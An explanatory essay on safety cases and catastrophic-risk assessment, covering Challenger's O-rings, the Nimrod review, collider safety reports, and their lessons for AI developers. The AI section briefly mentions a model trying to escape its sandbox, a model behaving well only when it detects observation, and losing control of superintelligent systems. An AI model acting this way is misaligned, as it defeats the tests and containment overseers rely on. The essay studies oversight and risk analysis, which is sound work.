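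Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" because the gas had eroded the rings to only a third of the depth at which one failed in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. An engineer would conclude that the bridge had no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

The leak test made the damage more common. Technicians forced air into each joint after assembly to check the rings, and this test was Thiokol and NASA's main evidence that the seal worked. But the air could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint, where the booster joins its exhaust nozzle, from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch. The share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Thiokol and NASA understood the connection but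 kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure might miss a faulty seal.

Flight 51-C was the coldest launch up to that point, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol told Marshall that cold made leaks more likely. An 18-page briefing mentioned temperature, but by the top-level review it had been cut to a single chart that did not. The chart listed redundancy as a reason to fly, although NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup ring two years earlier.

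Space Shuttle managers treated past survival as evidence of safety, a practice Feynman called "a kind of Russian roulette". When a damaged O-ring held, they took that as a reason to accept the next damaged one.

### A launch constraint that stopped no launches

After engineers discovered the failed O-ring from flight 51-B in June 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the Shuttle. In principle, the Shuttle could not fly until the problem was solved or shown not to threaten the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was still within the range seen on earlier flights and whether the earlier analysis still held.

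The constraint applied only to the nozzle joint, although the joints between the segments had less reliable backups. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July that if the same thing happened in a segment joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had been wrong about one kind of joint, NASA should at least have suspected it was wrong about the other.

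The managers above Mulloy apparently didn't know about the constraint, although NASA's procedures required Marshall to report it to them. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Commission criticised a tendency to contain serious problems and resolve them internally. Headquarters did get a detailed briefing on the damage in August 1985, which the Commission thought should have been enough to halt flights. But in that briefing, Thiokol and Marshall recommended that the Shuttle keep flying while they looked for a solution.

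In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem. Its engineer Brian Russell gave 17 reasons for doing so, although nobody had fixed the joint. When the Commission's chairman asked why he would close it, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was a mistake and that he had meant to keep the problem open. As a result, the constraint didn't come up at the flight readiness review.

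Reviews could no longer stop a Shuttle launch. The engineers who knew most about the seal had no authority to ground the Shuttle, and the senior managers with that authority relied on shortened accounts from people who wanted to keep flying. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this problem by calling for a written dissent and letting any of three leaders veto a run.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall that cold could stiffen the O-rings and cause a disaster. Company executives and Marshall's managers rejected calls for a delay, as *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre, recounts. In judging the risk from cold, the managers compared only flights that had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above.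 If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300.

Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. NASA had the data for this comparison, but no one had made it.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Feynman asked people in the Shuttle programme how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers estimated around 1 in 100, while managers estimated as low as 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

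The estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much:

- NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000.
- The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000.
- Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300.
- An independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

The Shuttle's boosters were solid rockets, and 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wasn't sure whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

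The Shuttle's record of 24 safe flights before Challenger was weak evidence on whether the risk of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as managers did. Someone who considered the two estimates equally likely before the first launch would still have given the engineers' figure a 44% probability after those 24 flights. The loss of Challenger would then have raised that probability to 99.9%. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

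NASA engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand. NASA's written rationale didn't give a probability for the failure of the booster joint, so nobody had to reconcile the two. Recording both estimates in that document would have revealed the disagreement before the accident.

Feynman admired one part of the programme, the testing of the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as serious, even though the error had caused no harm. He saw no sign there of people gradually fooling themselves. The National Research Council was less impressed, because the same contractor, IBM, wrote the software and carried out most of the independent checks. The group's attitude may have mattered more than its position in the organisation, but management was already suggesting cuts to the tests,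 and a group inside the contractor would have found those cuts harder to resist than an outside group.

### Vaughan's account of the people involved

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that most of the managers had followed NASA's rules, and that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. When a shuttle returned with an unexpected form of damage, engineers acknowledged it, tested it, found an explanation and formally accepted the risk. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

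If her account is right, the problem is harder to fix. NASA could have replaced reckless managers or threatened them with punishment, but threats would have done little to change managers who sincerely thought they were being careful, because nobody saw a violation to report. Her account also explains how people could produce so much paperwork with so little alarm. Each decision seemed only a small step from the one before, and someone would have had to compare the damage of 1985 with the original design to see how far the standard had moved.

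Waivers had become routine elsewhere in the programme too. NASA had rules for when conditions were good enough to launch, and it waived an average of two per launch. The National Research Council wanted to ban waivers for most of these rules. A ban would be a crude solution for a risk log, but it would prevent anyone from talking a tired manager out of a rule the night before a launch.

### The Nimrod safety case

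The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for more than 30 years. The Nimrod lost in 2006 caught fire soon after refuelling in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer appointed by the government to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the danger in stages, first by adding ducts and then by adding equipment for mid-air refuelling.

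Unlike NASA, the Ministry of Defence had a formal safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, did the first two phases. A project team at the ministry did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

He found that most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. This combined two of the mechanisms at NASA, since they inferred safety from past survival and wrote the document to fit that conclusion.

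When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still "open", meaning that the work on them was unfinished, and about 30% were "unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. The duct hazard, H73, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company had given the impression that the task was complete and had deliberately not disclosed how much remained. The ministry's team and QinetiQ signed the work off, though he found that the team hadn't read the reports carefully and QinetiQ hadn't checked them properly.

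The ministry's team then had to rate the remaining hazards itself. It judged that a fire from H73 would be catastrophic but was improbable, which made the risk "tolerable" under its rules. The RAF's own Board of Inquiry found that the safety case had rated a fuel leak as "improbable", defined as happening once or twice in the life of the fleet, when fault records showed an average of about 40 leaks a year between 1983 and 2006, or more than 900 in total. Most leaks would not have reached a hot duct, so the records don't give the probability of a fire. But anyone who checked them could have seen that the safety case underestimated the frequency of leaks, the first step towards a fire, by a factor of several hundred.

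In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which could have prompted someone to reopen the entry. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a wake-up call, but the fleet kept flying with the same hazard.

The Nimrod's reviewers failed in a different way from NASA's. NASA's engineers argued about the seal for years, but the argument was less visible at higher levels of the organisation. The Nimrod's review involved two organisations and an adviser described as independent, so each could assume that another had read the file carefully. A fourth signatory would not have helped unless they had a reason to read it.

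### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is partly what a safety case asks people to do. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend, through confirmation bias, to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to assume instead that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause harm. She used the Nimrod as an example of how a safety case can go wrong.

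Defenders of safety cases answer critics in three main ways. First, they argue that the Nimrod team's poor work doesn't discredit the method, and Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases. Second, they argue that confirmation bias also appears without safety cases. NASA had no formal safety case for the booster joint, yet the National Research Council found that NASA's rationales seemed "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'". Third, they build doubt into the method. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, require developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong.

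The first answer is the weakest. If competent organisations regularly turn safety cases into paperwork, that is a fact about the method as people use it. The NASA example is more convincing, but it supports Leveson's diagnosis as much as it rebuts it. It suggests the bias comes from having the people who want to proceed write the justification, whatever they call it. Searching for defeaters should help if the searcher gains something by finding one, but a project team looking for doubts about its own project may well stop after finding the ones it can answer.

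Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the name wouldn't assume the equipment was safe. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the people who operate the equipment rather than by consultants. He also called for an independent regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The regulator is probably the most important of these changes, because without one, nobody outside the project would have had the power to reject even a better document.

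### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Buhl and colleagues conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and this is unlikely to change soon. Major accidents are rare, so even a large improvement is hard to detect. If an industry averages one disaster every ten years and safety cases halve that rate, the chance of going 20 years without a disaster rises from 14% to 37%. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only modest evidence that safety cases had helped.

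Regulators also tend to introduce safety cases together with other reforms. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator and accepted more than 100 recommendations from the public inquiry. If platforms then became safer, it would be hard to tell how much the safety cases contributed.

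Because disasters are rare, researchers could instead plant known flaws in a set of safety cases and count how many the reviewers find. They could also compare reviewers who receive a safety case with reviewers who receive only the underlying test results. Neither study would show whether safety cases save lives, but either would test Leveson's claim about bias fairly directly.

### How AI researchers divide on false assurance

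The same disagreement now exists in AI. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, expects safety cases to help mostly by making the researchers who write them think more clearly. For example, writing about misbehaviour too rare for tests to catch led him to suggest that developers may need a mix of models that are unlikely to share the same faults, so that one bad argument can't spread to every copy.

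Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks that trying to write a safety case would instead damage researchers' judgement, because they would be arguing that a model is safe. This is close to Leveson's objection. He also worries about tests that would go into a safety case if the results were good, but wouldn't change anybody's behaviour if they were bad. NASA's launch constraint worked in much this way, since it led to a review before each flight and the reviews always approved the launch.

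Greenblatt and Clymer disagree less about what companies should do now. Both favour risk reports, which describe the risks a developer has found, over safety cases, which argue that its model is safe. Greenblatt doubts that companies could make a strong safety case for the most dangerous systems in the next few years, or that they would slow down if they couldn't. Clymer also thinks risk reports are more politically realistic, because safety cases take more work and create a stricter barrier to development. Anthropic's risk reports have the kind of name Haddon-Cave wanted. The name makes it easier to admit that a risk exists, as Anthropic did when it raised its risk rating to "low", but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

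### Where the comparison with AI developers holds

An AI developer's staff are in much the same position as NASA's engineers. They know the system best, they work for an organisation with a schedule, and they write the argument for continuing. Near misses can mislead them too. When a model tries to leave its sandbox and fails, the developer may count the attempt as proof that the sandbox works. That is partly right, because engineers build sandboxes to withstand attacks, whereas the Shuttle's O-rings were not designed to withstand hot gas. But the developer also trained the model not to attack, and the attempt shows that this protection failed.

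AI developers have some advantages over NASA. The Shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident, while a widely used model may handle millions of tasks a day, so developers can measure small failures and attempted ones far more precisely. Many developers can also repeat an incident in a closed environment, whereas NASA could not reasonably have launched a Shuttle at 31°F as a test.

Two other differences make an AI developer's judgement less reliable. NASA and Thiokol kept the same basic joint for years, so a rationale written in 1982 still described roughly the same object in 1985. A new AI model can replace the old one within months, and an entry written for the old model may not apply to it. Tests may also be less informative for a model than for an O-ring. Cold stiffened the O-ring in the laboratory just as it did on the launch pad, but a model might behave well only when it detects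 signs that it is being observed.

The crews of the Shuttle and the Nimrod had volunteered for dangerous work, although Feynman complained that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. Most of the people an AI catastrophe could harm have not agreed to the risk. After Challenger, NASA grounded the Shuttle for more than two and a half years, and investigators questioned the engineers and published their memos. The worst failures that AI developers write about might leave nobody able to carry out such an investigation.

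## Physicists' reports that ruled out a global catastrophe

Physicists have had to explain in writing several times why an experiment would not destroy the world. Three of their arguments are public. One is about a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, and the other two are about particle colliders.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a report dated 1946.

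The physicists compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know a value, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They were uneasy that the margin became small at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to those temperatures.

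The three physicists gave no probability. They admitted that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The physicist Adrian Kent recounts this history in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) without mentioning any outside review, which wartime secrecy would have made difficult.

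In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent couldn't see how any calculation would have produced the figure and asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the analysis was definitive, that it didn't yield a probability, and that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

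### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek published a letter dismissing the idea that it could make a black hole, but he also mentioned a different disaster, which he called "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), that mention prompted a surge of press inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

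Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three failure modes:

- **A black hole that swallows the Earth.** Even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the effect, gravity in a collision would be about 10^22 times too weak to form one.
- **A change in the vacuum.** Empty space might be in an unstable state, and a violent collision might tip it into another. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have already caused about 10^47 comparable collisions, and RHIC would add only 2 × 10^11. Dividing the second number by the first gives a bound of 2 × 10^-36.
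- **A strangelet.** This hypothetical clump of "strange" matter could convert every nucleus it touched, until it had converted the whole planet. Strange matter would have to be stable, survive in tiny lumps and carry a negative charge, and a collision would have to be able to produce such a lump. The committee thought each of these unlikely.

The committee considered its theoretical arguments sufficient but also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. The comparison isn't exact, because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it did any damage, while one made at RHIC could be almost at rest. The bound on the risk therefore depends on which lunar collisions count as similar to RHIC's. The table gives the committee's revised bounds, with expected deaths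 calculated by Kent's method for a population of 6 billion.

| Lunar collisions used | Upper bound over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | None | No limit |

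The last row is the closest to the actual experiment, and it provides no reassurance. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggested that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets. That may well be right, but the strongest bound from the Moon then relies partly on the theory it was supposed to support. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz separately used the observed rate of exploding stars to get a bound of 1 in 50 million. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes several ways such bounds could fail, though none of them affected the theoretical arguments.

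The bounds are also weaker than they look. Each is set at the level of risk where the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival would be unsurprising even if the risk were that high. By the 3/n rule, bounds with 95% confidence would be three times as high.

### Kent's question about acceptable risk

Kent mainly objected that the physicists had called their bounds reassuring without asking how small a risk of killing everyone must be to be acceptable. In the first version of the RHIC review, the committee wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Even the bound of 1 in 50 million allows 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad.

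Dar and colleagues had also written that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, so at the bound the expected number of catastrophes is

50,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 1.

A risk of that size would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth at some point during the period.

To find a better standard, Kent turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which didn't accept a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. The same expected harm, spread over everyone alive, gives a limit of

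(10^-6 × 5) / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 a year.

The exploding-star bound is 2 × 10^-9 a year, about two million times higher than Kent's limit. That limit falls to about 10^-22 if future generations count too. Some people involved in the decision had discussed a looser standard, accepting any risk below that of extinction by asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

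He said that the bounds were upper limits and that the true risk might be zero. He left open whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit on risk before an experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it.

Jaffe and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. In their revised paper they removed the reassuring descriptions, thanked Kent, and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They relied on the theoretical arguments instead and complained that worst-case analysis requires people to bend the laws of physics. De Rújula was less receptive and called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

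The committee was entitled to say that acceptable risk lay outside its expertise, but someone else then had to decide what risk was acceptable. The committee corrected the assessment on which RHIC's authorisation had relied, but as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to authorise RHIC again on the basis of the revised version. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

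### The Large Hadron Collider

Five years later CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its management commissioned a safety report from five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) covered the same three dangers as the RHIC review and added magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might break up protons.

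"Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions" (2008) again relied mainly on an argument about cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth. The LHC would produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two largest detectors. The Earth had therefore already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, though, while one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered this in layers:

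1. A microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once. Physicists widely expect this, but nobody has observed it directly.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and neither has suffered any visible harm.
3. If it were also neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or cosmic rays would have made similar black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to trap them, and astronomers can see that old ones have survived.

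This layered argument is better than a single calculation because each layer is meant to hold if the one before it fails. For strangelets, the physicists used seven years of RHIC data to support their claim that collisions are far too hot to make them. They also planned to test that claim early, since the LHC's first thousand collisions between heavy nuclei would be enough, but they could only do so after the machine had started.

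Ellis and colleagues found "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no overall probability. In a talk, however, one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

The review was more formal than RHIC's. In the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, endorsed LSAG's conclusions. CERN describes the full committee as 20 independent outside scientists and reports that they agreed unanimously. They didn't work for CERN, but they advised its governing council on science. One panel member, Peter Braun-Munzinger, had co-written strangelet calculations that the RHIC committee used. The panel only partly met Kent's request for experts in risk and people with no stake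 in the experiment.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. This problem would remain even if the reviewers were perfectly independent.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of X is the sum of two cases:

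P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies P(X|A), but the public bears the risk P(X).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and even a flawed argument would leave only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

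P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so it would still be about one in a million if the calculation had given 10^-40 or the authors had called the catastrophe impossible.

When a risk estimate is close to zero, a flaw could mean that the true risk is much higher than the estimate, but at most slightly lower.

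### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on P(not A), the chance of a flaw. In a large database of biomedical papers, about 1 in 16,000 had been retracted. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

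These rates come largely from medicine, and many of the errors probably didn't affect a paper's conclusion. A physics report that many experts have checked should be less likely to be wrong. But journals don't retract every flawed paper, so retractions undercount serious mistakes.

A more relevant example from the physicists' own record is Castle Bravo, a bomb the United States tested in 1954. Its Los Alamos designers understood the underlying theory and knew the stakes were high. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

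The RHIC argument had a flaw too. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth even if such disasters destroyed most planets. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a low bound, less than one in a trillion a year. But by then RHIC had been running for five years, and its expert reviewers had missed the flaw. Advances in string theory also undermined Wilczek's original reason for ruling out black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. Kent also had to correct his paper in 2015 because he had mistakenly doubled one of the RHIC bounds.

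Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk Dar and colleagues were trying to bound.

### The chance of disaster if the argument fails

P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is harder to estimate because the flaw could be anything from a misplaced decimal point to a mistake in fundamental physics. Most flaws would not make an experiment more dangerous. The lithium reaction that designers overlooked made their bomb about twice as powerful as they expected, but the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the safety argument for RHIC had no effect on what the collider did.

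The total risk depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. In the example, if that chance is 1 in 10, the total risk is 1 in 10,000. If it is only 1 in a billion, the total risk is still 1 in a billion and the correction doesn't matter. Nobody has data that could show which figure is closer to the truth.

Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards for the LHC. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people. The second term could then be no more than

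1,000 / (6.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-7.

If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of a catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a further argument. On these terms, the case in the LHC safety report was incomplete, though this doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous.

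A safety conclusion is more reliable when several independent arguments support it. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the black-hole analysis for its layers of argument. But arguments by the same few people, using related theories, are unlikely to be fully independent. Ord and colleagues also recommended that a second team try to prove the danger real, which is similar to the written dissent in OpenAI's guidelines.

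Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. They give the example of dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of ending the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, they say, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to the chance that their own method is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate rises to about one in ten million.

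### Tegmark's proposal for AI

In 2025 Tegmark, who had helped find the gap in the RHIC argument, proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build one. He called it the Compton constant, after Compton's figure for the bomb, which Compton never calculated if Bethe was right. Los Alamos did have an argument about energy gains and losses that other physicists could check, which is the part of the precedent most worth copying.

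The main objection is that AI has no settled theory from which to calculate such a number. Konopinski and his colleagues hadn't measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but nuclear physics let them choose a value that was almost certainly too high. AI researchers have no comparable upper limit for how persistent or deceptive a future model might be. They also have no equivalent of cosmic rays, which reassured physicists because many had more energy than any collider could produce, since the AI systems people have already used safely are less capable than the ones that worry them.

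The formula shows what this does to a calculation. Suppose a company puts the chance of losing control at one in a million, but the theory behind that figure is as likely to be wrong as right. Someone who ignores the company's argument thinks the chance is 1 in 10. Combining the two gives

(0.5 × 10^-6) + (0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 5%.

The company's calculation has only halved the risk this person started with, and making it a thousand times more optimistic would change almost nothing.

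*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the complaint that nobody can get probabilities for AI disasters by noting that the engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise, disputed expert judgements. Waiting doesn't spare them from making such judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to ask companies for an estimate, but not to treat that estimate like the Los Alamos result. A company that took up Tegmark's proposal could publish three numbers: the risk if its argument is sound, the chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk if the argument is wrong. Critics would probably accept the first number and dispute the other two.
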